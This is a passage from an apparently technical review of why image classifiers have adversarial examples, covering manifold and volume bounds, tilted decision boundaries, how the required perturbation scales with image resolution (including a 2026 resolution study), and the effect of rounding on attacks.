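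The limits are also estimates, because nobody can calculate L exactly for a trained generator. The researchers searched around 100 random lists for the largest change in the image. If they missed larger changes, the published limits are too low. But a limit based on the steepest direction is too high if the generator is steep in only a few directions. Measuring distances between lists instead of images removes this problem. The limit is then 1.6% of a typical list's length, and the classifiers reached 0.61% to 0.66% on SVHN and 0.25% to 0.36% on CIFAR-10.

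These figures describe generated images. For real images, Fawzi and colleagues prove a version that limits the average perturbation and adds to that limit the distance between the real and generated distributions, which is the average change needed to turn one into the other. The limit for real photographs is therefore higher when the generator imitates them less well.

### Generators with separated classes

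A continuous generator that produces two separated classes must also produce images between them, because the set of all lists is connected. Suppose the two classes are equally common and only 1% of the generator's images fall in the gap between them. By the isoperimetric inequality, some lists of one class must lie within about 0.025 of lists of the other, so L is at least 40 times the width of the gap. The theorem guarantees that 83% of images are vulnerable to perturbations of size 2L, which is at least 80 times the width of the gap.

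If no images fall in the gap, the generator must jump across it. The general form of the theorem allows jumps by replacing Lt with the largest change in the image that a change of up to t in the list can cause. Near a jump, this change is at least as large as the gap, however small t is, so the theorem guarantees nothing for perturbations smaller than the gap. Fawzi and colleagues therefore count generators that use a different function for each class as non-smooth.

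They conclude that if people resist small perturbations, no smooth generator with a very large number of inputs can describe natural images. Their limits for generators with 100 inputs are too high to conflict with human robustness. The theorem does not settle whether robust classifiers exist for natural images, because it depends on a property of those images that researchers have measured only through imperfect generators.

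### Why off-manifold bounds must depend on training

Letting an attacker leave the manifold can only shrink the smallest successful perturbation. Fawzi and colleagues prove that a suitable classifier limits this reduction to a factor of two. They convert any classifier f into one that finds the generated image nearest to its input and returns f's label for that image.

Suppose an attacker moves a generated image x by a distance s. The generated image nearest to the result is at most s away from it, since x itself is that close, and so is at most 2s from x. If the label changes, f must give a different label to a generated image within 2s of x. So if f resists all perturbations smaller than ρ along the manifold, the new classifier resists all perturbations smaller than ρ/2 in any direction.

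Therefore, no theorem that holds for every classifier can show that off-manifold robustness is less than half of on-manifold robustness. The ratio is far lower than half for the ordinary CIFAR-10 networks in the table. The perturbation they withstood in any direction was 21 and 30 times smaller than the one along the manifold, compared with 4 times smaller after adversarial training. The extra weakness must come from how the networks learn, so theorems about it have to assume a training method.

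### The tube around the manifold

*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) lets an attacker start from any point on the manifold. To resist every perturbation of size at most ε, a classifier must then be correct at every point within ε of the manifold. These points form a tube around it. For example, the tube around a one-dimensional wire in ordinary space is a thin three-dimensional cylinder.

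Adversarial training teaches a network to answer correctly in a ball around each training image. If the training images lie on a straight line, spaced so that their balls of radius ε just touch, the balls cover every point of the line. By direct calculation, they fill two thirds of the tube of radius ε around the line in three dimensions, but only 4.5% of it in 784 dimensions.

The reason is that a point at distance s along the wire from a bead's centre and distance t off the wire is in the bead only if s² + t² is at most ε². In many dimensions, nearly all of the tube's volume lies close to its outer surface, so for most points t is close to ε, and such a point is in the bead only if s is close to zero.

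Surfaces with more dimensions are even harder to cover. If training images form a regular grid on a flat two-dimensional surface, with every point of the surface within ε of an image, the balls of radius ε around the images fill at most π/n of the tube, where n is the number of pixel values. This share is 0.4% for 28 by 28 grey images and 0.002% for 224 by 224 colour images. For a ten-dimensional surface in 784 dimensions, it is about 3 parts in a billion (all calculated from Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's formula). For any manifold of finite size and any fixed number of training images, the share goes to zero as the codimension grows.

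These shares prove that correct answers inside the balls don't guarantee correct answers throughout the tube. They don't prove that adversarial training fails, because the network may still label the rest of the tube correctly.

### When the nearest training image is enough

A classifier that copies the label of the nearest training image needs fewer images. Let 2r be the smallest distance between the classes, and suppose that every point of each class lies within h of a training image of that class. A point in the tube that is at most ε from class A is then at most ε + h from some training image of A, and at least 2r − ε from every image of another class. The nearest training image therefore has the right label if h is less than 2(r − ε).

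A method that is correct only within a distance r of each training image needs ε + h ≤ r, so the spacing h can be only half as large. In d dimensions, halving the spacing multiplies the number of images by about 2^d. For two parallel flat surfaces, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell calculate the exact requirements and find that the ratio between them is at least 2^(d/2), or 1,024 for d = 20.

Neither condition depends on n, but both require huge training sets when d is large. For a flat 20-dimensional class that is 20r wide in each direction, a regular grid with h = r works out to about 10^33 points. No real image dataset is known to meet the condition.

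Small artificial datasets can meet this condition. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell sampled 450 training points from two parallel planes, so that each point of the planes was within 1 of a training point and the planes were 2 apart. Adversarially trained networks still had adversarial examples closer than 1, and these became easier to find as the codimension grew. Increasing the training set to 6,498 points made the networks more robust, but still less robust than nearest-neighbour classification with 450 points.

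The MNIST results are harder to interpret. Under L-infinity changes of 0.5, nearest-neighbour classification was 78% accurate on images that reduced an adversarially trained network's accuracy to 0%. However, those images were designed to fool the network, and an attack designed for the nearest-neighbour rule fooled that rule but not the network.

### A trade-off between norms

The best boundary also depends on how perturbation size is measured. For two concentric spheres, the boundary as far as possible from both in L2 distance is the sphere halfway between them. For L-infinity distance, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell locate the boundary above the top of the inner sphere by placing a cube there whose corners just touch the outer sphere. The boundary passes through the cube's centre.

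Gilmer and colleagues used spheres of radius 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions. For these, the L-infinity boundary comes within an L2 distance of 0.033 of the inner sphere, whereas the halfway sphere is 0.15 away (own calculation). The smaller distance shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the dimension n grows, so a classifier that learns the L-infinity boundary has L2 adversarial examples close to the inner sphere. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell give this as the reason an MNIST network trained against L-infinity changes fell to 35% accuracy under L2 attacks.

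They also conclude that no boundary can be optimally robust in every norm. Their example doesn't establish this, because they define a boundary's robustness as the smallest perturbation that crosses it from any point, and by that definition the halfway sphere is the best boundary in both norms. The smallest L-infinity distance between the spheres is 0.3/√500, or 0.0134, along a diagonal direction. The halfway sphere withstands half of that everywhere, which is the most any boundary can achieve (arithmetic). The trade-off arises only for classifiers that maximise the L-infinity distance separately at each point.

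### Tilted boundaries

*A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) explains how a boundary can separate the data perfectly and still lie very close to it. Suppose every input has two values, and the second is always 0. The first is −1 for class A and 1 for class B. A vertical boundary through the origin separates the classes and is at distance 1 from both.

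Rotating the boundary by 89 degrees lays it almost along the horizontal axis. It still passes between the classes, so every label stays the same, but the distance from either class to the boundary is now cos 89°, or about 0.017. The shortest perturbation that crosses the boundary is almost vertical, and the data never vary vertically (arithmetic).

This can also happen when the data are only nearly flat. Tanay and Griffin consider normally distributed data with a variance of 1 in one direction and one millionth in the other. Rotating the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes 0.2% of the labels but brings the boundary about six times closer to a typical input (a calculated figure).

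A tilted boundary is possible whenever the data have a direction of little variation, but a training method may avoid it. Tanay and Griffin trained a linear classifier on 100 by 100 images whose left half was random noise and whose right half was entirely black or entirely white, so the images of each class lie on a flat surface of codimension 5,000. The classifier gave almost no weight to the noise and equal weight to the pixels on the right, so an attacker must turn the whole right half grey to reach the boundary. On a pixel scale of 0 to 1, this changes 5,000 pixels by 0.5 each, which gives an L2 size of about 35. In their other experiments, strong tilting appeared when they used too little regularisation, a penalty on large weights that discourages a classifier from fitting chance patterns in the training data.

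### Networks trained on data in a subspace

Random starting weights can tilt a neural network's decision boundary. Melamed and colleagues study networks with one hidden layer whose training images all lie in a flat subspace. Each training step changes a hidden neuron's weights by a weighted sum of training images, which also lies in the subspace. The component of the weights perpendicular to the subspace therefore keeps its random initial value. This component has no effect on the output for training images, but it changes the output when an attacker moves an image off the subspace.

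They prove that the resulting slope is at least √(qℓ/(2n)) with high probability, where ℓ is the codimension and q is the share of hidden neurons active for the image. If half of the neurons are active and nearly all directions lead off the subspace, so ℓ is close to n, the bound works out to a change in output of about 0.5 per unit of L2 distance, whatever the value of n. For images of length √n, the perturbation needed for a fixed change in output therefore becomes a smaller fraction of the image's length as n grows.

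A second theorem shows that a perturbation off the subspace can change the label, which a slope at one point doesn't guarantee. The perturbation's size is at most a constant times the network's output, and the same direction works for every image in the subspace, with its sign reversed for the other label. The proof requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1) log(m²n), where m is the number of hidden neurons. This limits the network to three hidden neurons for 28 by 28 grey images and about 200 for 224 by 224 colour images (arithmetic). Melamed and colleagues attribute the condition to their method of proof and also observed the effect in larger networks.

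Both theorems depend on the training procedure. Starting with smaller random weights reduces the slope, and so does regularisation, which shrinks the unused weights at every step. In tests on MNIST images reduced to 32 dimensions, smaller starting weights meant that attacks off the subspace and unrestricted attacks required larger perturbations, but attacks within the subspace were almost unaffected.

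Haldar and colleagues argue that this can't be the main cause of off-manifold attacks, because the effect disappears if training continues to convergence. The weights then approach a combination of training images, and the random remainder becomes negligible. In their model, the images form several clusters, each on its own low-dimensional surface and shifted by a random vector in the full space. The network learns to use these shifts, so its weights have a component that points off the surfaces even at convergence. An attacker can exploit that component without altering the underlying signal. The perturbation required shrinks as the gap between the input dimension and the dimension of the surfaces grows, and its size in the L-infinity norm tends to zero.

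Their assumptions are far from fitting the dimensions estimated for real images. One condition requires the number of clusters times √d ln d to be less than about d/10, where d is the dimension of the surfaces, up to a constant that the main statement does not specify. If the constant is 1, the minimum for even two clusters works out to more than 46,000 dimensions, whereas the estimates for MNIST and CIFAR-10 are at most 38.

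### Evidence for and against off-manifold explanations

Finding that a perturbation points off the manifold is weak evidence by itself, because almost every direction does when the codimension is high. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell trained networks to separate two concentric circles and measured the angle between each perturbation and the directions perpendicular to the circle. The table compares their results with the calculated share for random directions.

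| Codimension | Perturbations within 10 degrees of perpendicular | Random directions within 10 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | over 99.9% |

Only the first two rows differ much from chance. At codimension 1, the perpendicular direction leads straight to the other circle, so a perfect classifier would give the same result.

Comparing the sizes of attacks on and off the manifold is more informative. The factors of 21 and 30 for CIFAR-10 support the off-manifold explanation, although a search restricted to generated images may miss the smallest perturbation. Experiments on how boundaries develop also support this explanation. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) describes two phases of training, in which the boundary first moves very close to the whole manifold and then bends slightly around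 the training images to put each on its correct side. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) reports that adversarial examples for networks trained against stronger attacks lie closer to the manifold, and conjectures that adversarial training removes the tilt.

More recently, Salvatore and colleagues measured the number of dimensions in which images can vary while a network still confidently assigns them to the same class. Across 18 networks, those with fewer such dimensions were more robust. A standard ImageNet network had more than 130,000 dimensions per class out of a possible 150,528, whereas natural images have about 20. CLIP, a network that matches images with text, had as many dimensions for a string of random letters as for "a photo of a bedroom", so the high number doesn't come from the complexity of the concept.

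Salvatore and colleagues model a class as an ellipsoid in the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-10 images to explain why a class with more dimensions would lie closer to every image. As the ellipsoid's dimension rises from very low to the maximum, its typical L2 distance from a random image falls from about 22 to about 7. A distance of 7 still works out to about 32 grey levels per pixel value, four times the usual attack size of 8, so the model accounts for only part of the closeness found in real networks.

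Adversarial examples also exist on the manifold, so leaving it can't be the whole explanation. In Gilmer and colleagues' experiments with two spheres, where the codimension is 1, the attack stayed on the sphere and still found errors close to typical points. In Fawzi and colleagues' experiments, perturbations along the manifold of at most 0.83% of an image's length changed the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network's label for a quarter of generated images. That is far below the estimated limit of 10%.

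## How the required perturbation changes with image resolution

Adding pixels to an image raises the input dimension n, and the bounds described so far give different results for how the L2 size of the smallest successful perturbation changes. It shrinks in Dube's bound for surrounded regions, stays the same in the volume bound for classes of fixed density, and grows for digits enlarged by repeating pixels. Real photographs gain detail at higher resolution, which a trained network may or may not use. The effect on real networks therefore depends on how their scores grow with n, and only experiments can measure it.

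### The linear argument

Goodfellow and colleagues started from the fact that an 8-bit image file discards any difference smaller than one grey level. A classifier should therefore give the same label to two images that differ by less than that in every value. They argued that even a very simple classifier can fail to do this if the images contain many values.

A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the products. It gives one label if this score is positive and another if it is negative. Suppose an attacker may change every value by up to e. The attacker raises the values with positive weights and lowers those with negative weights, so that every change pushes the score in the same direction. If the weights have an average magnitude of m, the score shifts by

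e × m × n.

If m = 0.1 and every value changes by one grey level, the shift works out to 0.31 for a 28 by 28 grey image and 59 for a 224 by 224 colour image. The L-infinity size of the change is one grey level in both cases.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested a linear classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when they changed every pixel value by 0.25, or 64 grey levels, in the most damaging direction.

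Moving a correctly classified image across a linear classifier's boundary produces an adversarial example only if the image's true label stays the same. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) considers true classes that are also separated by a flat boundary, at an angle θ to the classifier's. If an image is at distance d from the classifier's boundary and D from the true one, moving it perpendicularly just across the classifier's boundary brings it closer to the true boundary by d cos θ. The result is an adversarial example if d cos θ is less than D. When the boundaries are parallel, the classifier's must therefore be closer to the image than the true one. At 60 degrees, cos θ is 1/2, so the classifier's boundary only has to be less than twice as far away as the true one.

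### The score grows too

Tanay and Griffin objected that the score before any attack also grows with n. If the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution, both the score and the attacker's shift grow in proportion to n, so their ratio stays the same.

They demonstrated this with the same 3s and 7s at 28 by 28 pixels and enlarged by interpolation to 200 by 200. They added random noise of up to 0.05 per value to both sets. The linear classifiers had an error rate of 2.7% at both sizes. Fooling them on 99% of the test digits required a perturbation of L2 size 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Spread evenly over all values, that is 42 grey levels per value at the smaller size and 40 at the larger (arithmetic). The required change per value was therefore almost the same, even though the larger images had 51 times as many values.

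Dube raised the same objection and called the score that the attacker must overcome a moving target. He also presented a theorem that the linear model does not suffer from adversarial examples at all. In his proof, he notes that images can lie at any distance from the boundary, however large. But he doesn't establish how common each distance is, and images can also lie arbitrarily close to the boundary. The proof also requires unbounded pixel values, because no two images in the unit cube are more than √n apart. The moving-target objection is sound, but it only shows that the growth of e × m × n isn't enough to prove vulnerability.

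### Two rates of growth

The smallest change that flips the label depends on the ratio of the score to the weights. If we ignore the limits on pixel values, the smallest change per value is the size of the score divided by mn, and the smallest L2 change is the size of the score divided by the Euclidean length of the weights. Doubling all the weights also doubles the score, so neither threshold changes.

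If the weights keep the same distribution as n grows, and the typical score grows in proportion to n^a, then the threshold per value is proportional to n^(a − 1), the L2 threshold to n^(a − 1/2), and the mean squared error to n^(2a − 2).

- If the score grows as n (a = 1), the threshold per value is the same at every resolution, and the L2 threshold grows as √n. This happens when most pixels contribute evidence for the same label, as in the enlarged digits.
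- If the score grows as √n (a = 1/2), the threshold per value shrinks as 1/√n, and the L2 threshold is the same at every resolution. This happens when the contributions of different pixels mostly cancel.

The same classifier can show either behaviour, depending on the images. The table compares calculated figures for random static and for a photograph whose average value is 0.6 at every resolution, using the average-brightness classifier with a threshold of 0.5.

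| Image | Static, grey levels per value | Static, L2 | Photograph, grey levels per value | Photograph, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 by 28, grey | 2.1 | 0.23 | 25.5 | 2.8 |
| 32 by 32, colour | 1.1 | 0.23 | 25.5 | 5.5 |
| 224 by 224, colour | 0.15 | 0.23 | 25.5 | 38.8 |

The linear argument therefore holds for static but not for the photograph. Which case a neural network resembles depends on how its weights relate to the images.

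### Networks with random weights

Neural network training normally starts from random weights, which put the network in the √n case whatever the images look like. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) explains this with a single neuron connected to every pixel value. To keep the neuron's output at a steady size, programmers usually give the starting weights a variance of 1/n, so a typical weight has a magnitude of about 1/√n. The attacker can then shift the output by an amount proportional to e × √n instead of e × n, while the output itself doesn't grow with n. Going from a 28 by 28 grey image to a 224 by 224 colour image multiplies n by 192, and so √n by about 14.

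They prove that the same growth holds at the start of training for almost all standard networks that pass information in one direction, including convolutional ones, which apply the same small filter at every position of the image. They measure the gradient, the rate at which the training error changes with each pixel value. The sum of the gradient's absolute values, multiplied by e, approximates how much an attacker can raise the error by changing every pixel value by e.

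This sum also grew with n after training, both with and without adversarial training, but the effect weakened and eventually disappeared as regularisation increased. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found much larger gradients on test images than on training images. They suggest that away from the training images, networks may revert to the behaviour they had with their random starting weights. If so, theorems about random networks are relevant to trained ones.

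Other researchers have proved that random networks have adversarial examples, not just steep gradients. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) uses an isoperimetric inequality for rotations. Each rotation mixes the input's channels (the several numbers at each position) in the same way at every position.

1. Rotating the random weights of the first layer doesn't change their distribution. The network is therefore equally likely to treat the original image in a given way as to treat any rotated copy in that way.
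2. Suppose that reversing the sign of the input reverses the sign of the output. With an even number of channels, reversing all signs is itself a rotation, so at least half of the rotated copies have a positive or zero score, and at least half have a negative or zero score.
3. By the isoperimetric inequality, nearly all rotated copies lie close to a copy with the opposite label.
4. By step 1, the original image very probably does too.

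In a fully connected first layer, every neuron receives every pixel value, so all n values count as channels. Unless the original image's score is exactly zero, the theorem then guarantees, for any positive t, that an image with a different label lies within t/√(n − 2) times the original's length, with probability at least 1 − 2exp(−t²/32). At t = 10, these formulas give a probability of at least 91% and a distance within 36% of the image's length for a 28 by 28 grey image, or 2.6% for a 224 by 224 colour image. An image's length grows as √n, so the bound on the L2 distance stays roughly constant as resolution increases.

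The theorem gives no useful guarantee for a convolutional network that reads ordinary three-channel colour images. Even if we ignore the requirement that the number of channels be even, the guaranteed distance would work out to more than 2.7 times the image's length. But the image with all signs reversed always gets the opposite label, and it is only twice the image's length away.

Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, replace the number of channels with the total number of input values, n. For a fixed number of layers and a smooth activation function (the function a neuron applies to its weighted sum), they prove that a single step along the gradient changes the label with probability at least 95%. The step's L2 length has an upper limit that doesn't depend on n. This is essentially optimal, because a random linear classifier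 also requires a perturbation of about 1/√n of the image's length.

Their theorem still requires the number of channels in every layer, including the input, to be at least a constant times the natural logarithm of the number of positions. The theorem doesn't specify the constant. For 224 by 224 positions the logarithm is 10.8, so three colour channels are enough only if the constant is below about 0.28.

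### Enlarged digits

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues argue that for image classification, higher resolution "should help, not hurt", so the classifiers must be the problem. For example, Shafahi and colleagues enlarge digits by turning each pixel into a b by b block, which multiplies the best achievable L2 robustness by b.

Their theorem states that if every classifier for the small digits has an adversarial example within L2 distance ε for at least a share p of a class, then every classifier for the enlarged digits has one within bε for at least the same share. The converse also holds.

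To compare trained networks with this result, Shafahi and colleagues used digits at 28 by 28, 56 by 56 and 112 by 112 pixels, which have 784, 3,136 and 12,544 input values. Networks with ordinary training were far easier to fool on the larger digits. After adversarial training, the L2 size of the perturbation needed for a given success rate doubled each time the side length doubled, as the theorem predicts for the best possible classifiers.

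The enlarged images contain the same information as the originals, so they can't be harder to classify robustly. The ordinary networks' weakness at larger sizes must therefore come from how they were built and trained. One possible reason is that Shafahi and colleagues adapted only the fully connected layer to the new size. The convolutional filters kept their size in pixels, so they covered a smaller part of each enlarged digit.

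Shafahi and colleagues suspect that the adversarially trained networks were close to the fundamental limit. Besides the doubling, they cite the sudden change from robust to vulnerable as perturbations grow, which their volume bound also predicts. The doubling is weak evidence that the networks were near the limit, because it would also appear if training produced equally flawed networks at every size. For example, it would appear if the networks resisted only half of the achievable L2 perturbation size on both small and enlarged digits.

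Adding a plain border also raises n without adding information. Haldar and colleagues padded images from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with grey pixels and found that the trained networks became more vulnerable. A classifier could crop out the padding, and cropping never makes a perturbation larger, so the best achievable robustness stays the same in every norm. The extra vulnerability again comes from training.

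### Can more detail hurt the best classifier?

Unlike enlarged copies, photographs taken at higher resolution contain detail that the smaller versions lack, but half of the argument about enlarged digits still works for them. If each value of a small image is the average of a b by b block in the large one, we can apply any classifier for the small images to the large ones by averaging the blocks first.

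As with the enlarged digits, averaging divides the L2 size of any perturbation by at least b. If the small-image classifier resists all perturbations of L2 size r on some share of the images, the combined classifier therefore resists all perturbations of L2 size br on the same share. It tolerates the same mean squared error as before, because n is b² times as large. Averaging also can't increase the largest pixel change, so the L-infinity robustness is at least as good as before.

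So for any class of images, raising the resolution by a whole-number factor can't reduce the best achievable robustness per value, provided we accept the accuracy that was possible at the lower resolution. A task that depends on fine detail may need higher accuracy than that, in which case the argument gives no guarantee.

This is consistent with the volume bound, under which the change per value needed to fool any classifier on static shrinks as n grows. Averaging blocks of static gives nearly uniform grey images, which become harder to tell apart as the blocks get larger. The small-image classifier therefore has little robustness on these images, so a large-image classifier built from it gains little robustness on static.

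### Experiments with resized images

Several researchers have trained networks on the same pictures at different sizes. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) resized images from MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 by bilinear interpolation, which calculates each new value from the nearest old ones. Robustness generally fell as the images grew, but it was also poor for very small images under all but one of the attacks. Shrinking a picture too far may remove the features that distinguish the classes.

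These datasets have low native resolution, so enlarging them adds no detail. Haldar and colleagues used ImageNet photographs of dogs and churches, scaled to 64 by 64, 128 by 128 and 320 by 320 pixels, and trained a ResNet-18 network on each size. Vulnerability increased with resolution, although the estimated dimension of the image manifold hardly changed. They take this as support for their view that the gap between the manifold's dimension and that of the pixel space causes the vulnerability. However, raising the resolution also changes how much detail the network can use and how much of the picture each filter covers, and the experiment can't separate these effects from that of the gap.

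The 2026 study by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues is much larger. They shrank high-resolution images to 64 by 64, 128 by 128, 256 by 256 and 400 by 400 pixels, so n ranges from 12,288 to 480,000. The originals came from the three collections used in their other experiments: VegSeed (4,500 images), Food-30 (15,000) and ResynthDB (17,411).

For each collection and resolution, they trained four kinds of network. MobileNet, EfficientNet and ResNet-50 are convolutional networks already trained on ImageNet. The fourth added a small trainable classifier to CLIP's image encoder, which they left unchanged. They trained each kind in four ways: on ordinary images, with adversarial training, with JPEG compression of the inputs, and with denoising of the inputs. This makes 64 networks per collection and 192 in total.

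The attack moved each correctly classified test image in small steps along the gradient until its label changed. The researchers tuned the steps to keep the perturbation as small as possible, and recorded the mean squared error at which 90% of the attacks had succeeded. The next table gives this error, in millionths, for the most robust network at each resolution. The last column is calculated.

| Dataset | 64 by 64 | 128 by 128 | 256 by 256 | 400 by 400 | Fall from first to last |
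|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 667 | 100 | 73.6 | 43.2 | 15-fold |
| Food-30 | 316 | 149 | 86.5 | 56.8 | 6-fold |
| ResynthDB | 71.1 | 37.5 | 6.48 | 3.08 | 23-fold |

The error fell at every step in all three collections. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found the same trend at other success rates and concluded that adversarial examples become easier to construct as the input dimension increases.

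The size of the fall depends partly on which network was best at the lowest resolution. For VegSeed at 64 by 64 pixels, an adversarially trained EfficientNet was best, and its error then fell 30-fold. The error of the adversarially trained ResNet-50, which was best at the other three resolutions, started at 242 millionths and fell only 5.6-fold, almost exactly as on Food-30 (ratios calculated).

Higher-resolution networks were generally more accurate on unaltered images, so they could still give more correct answers overall than lower-resolution networks under very small perturbations, even though a larger share of their correct answers was vulnerable.

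### The same results in L2 size

The L2 size of the perturbation can rise even as the mean squared error falls, because it is the square root of the product of n and the error. Between the lowest and highest resolutions, n increases 39-fold, so the L2 size rises unless the error falls by a factor of at least 39.

For the most robust networks, the L2 size rises from 2.9 to 4.6 on VegSeed, from 2.0 to 5.2 on Food-30 and from 0.93 to 1.2 on ResynthDB. By this measure, attacks are harder at 400 by 400 pixels than at 64 by 64. The table shows each network's results, with errors again in millionths and calculated L2 sizes.

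| Dataset and network | Quantity | 64 by 64 | 128 by 128 | 256 by 256 | 400 by 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food-30, ResNet-50, adversarial training | MSE | 316 | 149 | 86.5 | 56.8 |
| | L2 | 1.97 | 2.71 | 4.12 | 5.22 |
| Food-30, ResNet-50, ordinary training | MSE | 13.5 | 4.86 | 2.08 | 1.72 |
| | L2 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| ResynthDB, ResNet-50, adversarial training | MSE | 51.5 | 8.13 | 0.935 | 0.219 |
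| | L2 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| ResynthDB, ResNet-50, ordinary training | MSE | 6.93 | 1.92 | 0.082 | 0.053 |
| | L2 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| ResynthDB, EfficientNet, ordinary training | MSE | 6.36 | 3.52 | 2.27 | 0.758 |
| | L2 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.60 |

On Food-30, the L2 size of the required perturbation is larger at the highest resolution than at the lowest for all three convolutional networks under all four kinds of training. On ResynthDB, it falls for ResNet-50 and rises for EfficientNet under all four kinds of training. For MobileNet, it falls under three and stays about the same under training with JPEG compression. The two ordinarily trained networks in the last rows of the table are about equally robust at 64 by 64 pixels, but at 400 by 400 the EfficientNet withstands perturbations with almost four times the L2 size that the other network can. So whether higher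 resolution makes an attack easier depends on the measure, the task and the network.

The next table shows how the threshold changes from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels, so we can compare the change with the growth rates derived earlier. All figures are calculated.

| Source of the figure | L2 size | Change per value | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score grows as n | 6.25 times larger | unchanged | unchanged |
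| Score grows as √n | unchanged | 6.25 times smaller | 39 times smaller |
| Dube's bound for surrounded regions | 6.25 times smaller | 39 times smaller | 1,526 times smaller |
| Food-30, ResNet-50, adversarial training | 2.6 times larger | 2.4 times smaller | 5.6 times smaller |
| ResynthDB, ResNet-50, ordinary training | 1.8 times smaller | 11 times smaller | 132 times smaller |
| ResynthDB, ResNet-50, adversarial training | 2.5 times smaller | 15 times smaller | 235 times smaller |

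The Food-30 network falls between the two linear cases, as if its score grew in proportion to about n^0.77. Some of the extra pixels evidently help it, but not enough to keep the change per value constant. Both ResNet-50 networks on ResynthDB lose robustness faster than a random linear classifier would, but more slowly than in Dube's bound. That bound describes uniformly chosen points, so results on photographs wouldn't test it. The volume bound with a fixed density predicts the √n case, but real image classes are too localised for it to apply.

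Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that the effect is strongest for ResynthDB because the networks there depend on weaker cues. Recognising food depends on shapes and colours that survive shrinking, but telling one image generator from another may depend on faint traces that are visible only at high resolution. An attacker needs only a faint perturbation to imitate or erase those traces. At 400 by 400 pixels, the typical size of the perturbations that fooled the ordinary ResNet-50 on ResynthDB works out to only 0.06 grey levels per value. Perturbations this small may not survive rounding to whole levels.

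### Images, networks or training?

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether geometry, the images or the networks cause the trend. Their results for CLIP help to narrow this down. CLIP's encoder accepts only 224 by 224 images, so the researchers resized every picture to that format, and the network's input dimension never changed. Even so, the error needed to fool the version with ordinary training fell 10-fold on VegSeed, 6.5-fold on Food-30 and 26-fold on ResynthDB between the lowest and highest resolutions (ratios calculated). An increase in the network's input dimension can't explain these falls.

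The resizing may explain part of them. If the attack alters a picture before the resizing step, the attacker can adjust only 12,288 values in a 64 by 64 picture, so the perturbation that reaches CLIP must be coarse. A 256 by 256 picture has 196,608 values and allows much finer patterns. Shrinking a larger picture also might not protect the network as well as averaging whole blocks would. Bilinear interpolation can calculate each new value from only the four nearest old ones, and an attacker can then concentrate the changes on the pixels that most affect the resized picture.

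The settings for adversarial training may also favour low resolutions. The researchers generated training perturbations with at most 200 steps of size 0.01 at every resolution. If each step has an L2 length of 0.01, as is usual for this kind of attack, no perturbation could be longer than 2. Spread evenly over all pixel values, an L2 length of 2 works out to 4.6 grey levels per value at 64 by 64 pixels but only 0.74 at 400 by 400. The high-resolution networks would then have trained against much smaller perturbations per value. This can't be the whole explanation, since the error also fell for networks without adversarial training.

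An adversarially trained Food-30 network for 64 by 64 images withstood an L2 perturbation size of about 2.0 at the 90% mark. The same network could classify 256 by 256 images if each 4 by 4 block of pixels were averaged first. By the averaging argument, an attacker would then need an L2 size of at least 7.9 for the same success rate, whereas the network trained directly on 256 by 256 images withstood only 4.1 (arithmetic). This comparison assumes that the attack found nearly the smallest perturbations, and that the network works as well on block averages as on the interpolated images it was trained on. If both assumptions hold, a more robust classifier for the larger images already exists, though with the lower accuracy that small images allow. The fall in the tolerated error from 316 to 86.5 millionths would then come from how the larger network was built and trained, not from a limit set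 by the photographs.

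## What rounding to whole pixel values does to real attacks

Most attack programs treat pixel values as real numbers, so they may return an image with a value such as 127.3 on the scale from 0 to 255. An 8-bit file stores only whole values, so saving the image rounds each value, and the network may then give the saved image its original label.

The bit-depth theorem avoids this problem because its proof gives every point of the cube the label of a nearby digital image. A real network computes a label for each point separately, so a point between digital images can have a different label from all the digital images around it.

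### A change that disappears

Suppose a classifier calls a 10 by 10 grey image "light" if its 100 pixel values add up to at least a certain total, and one image's total is 30 grey levels too low. Raising every value by 0.3 brings the total up to the threshold and changes the label. But the original values are whole numbers, so saving the altered image in whole pixel values rounds each one back and produces the original file.

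The attacker can instead concentrate the change, as with the average-brightness classifier earlier. Raising 30 of the values by one level each survives rounding but increases the L2 size from 3.0 to 5.5 grey levels. If the original change is a fraction u of a level in every value, concentrating it multiplies the L2 size by 1/√u. The increase is smaller if some values affect the label more than others, because the attacker can change those values.

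Rounding can also enlarge a perturbation. A change of 0.6 levels in every value becomes a change of one level.

Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020), in *What if Adversarial Samples were Digital Images?*, calculated the average effect of rounding on perturbations of a given length in a random direction. If the perturbation is large, rounding acts like independent noise and adds 1/12 of a squared grey level to the mean squared change. If it is small, most values return to their originals and the perturbation shrinks. For 299 by 299 colour images, rounding starts to enlarge the perturbation instead of shrinking it at a mean squared change of about 0.08, or roughly 0.28 grey levels per value.

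### The thresholds in the 2026 resolution study

Changing every value by one level gives an MSE of 15.4 millionths. Several of the 90% thresholds reported by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues are far below this. For the ResNet-50 with ordinary training at 400 by 400 pixels, the thresholds are 1.72 millionths on Food-30 and 0.0526 millionths on ResynthDB. Changing only 11% of the values by one level each would produce the Food-30 error, and changing 0.3% would produce the ResynthDB error (calculated from the reported thresholds).

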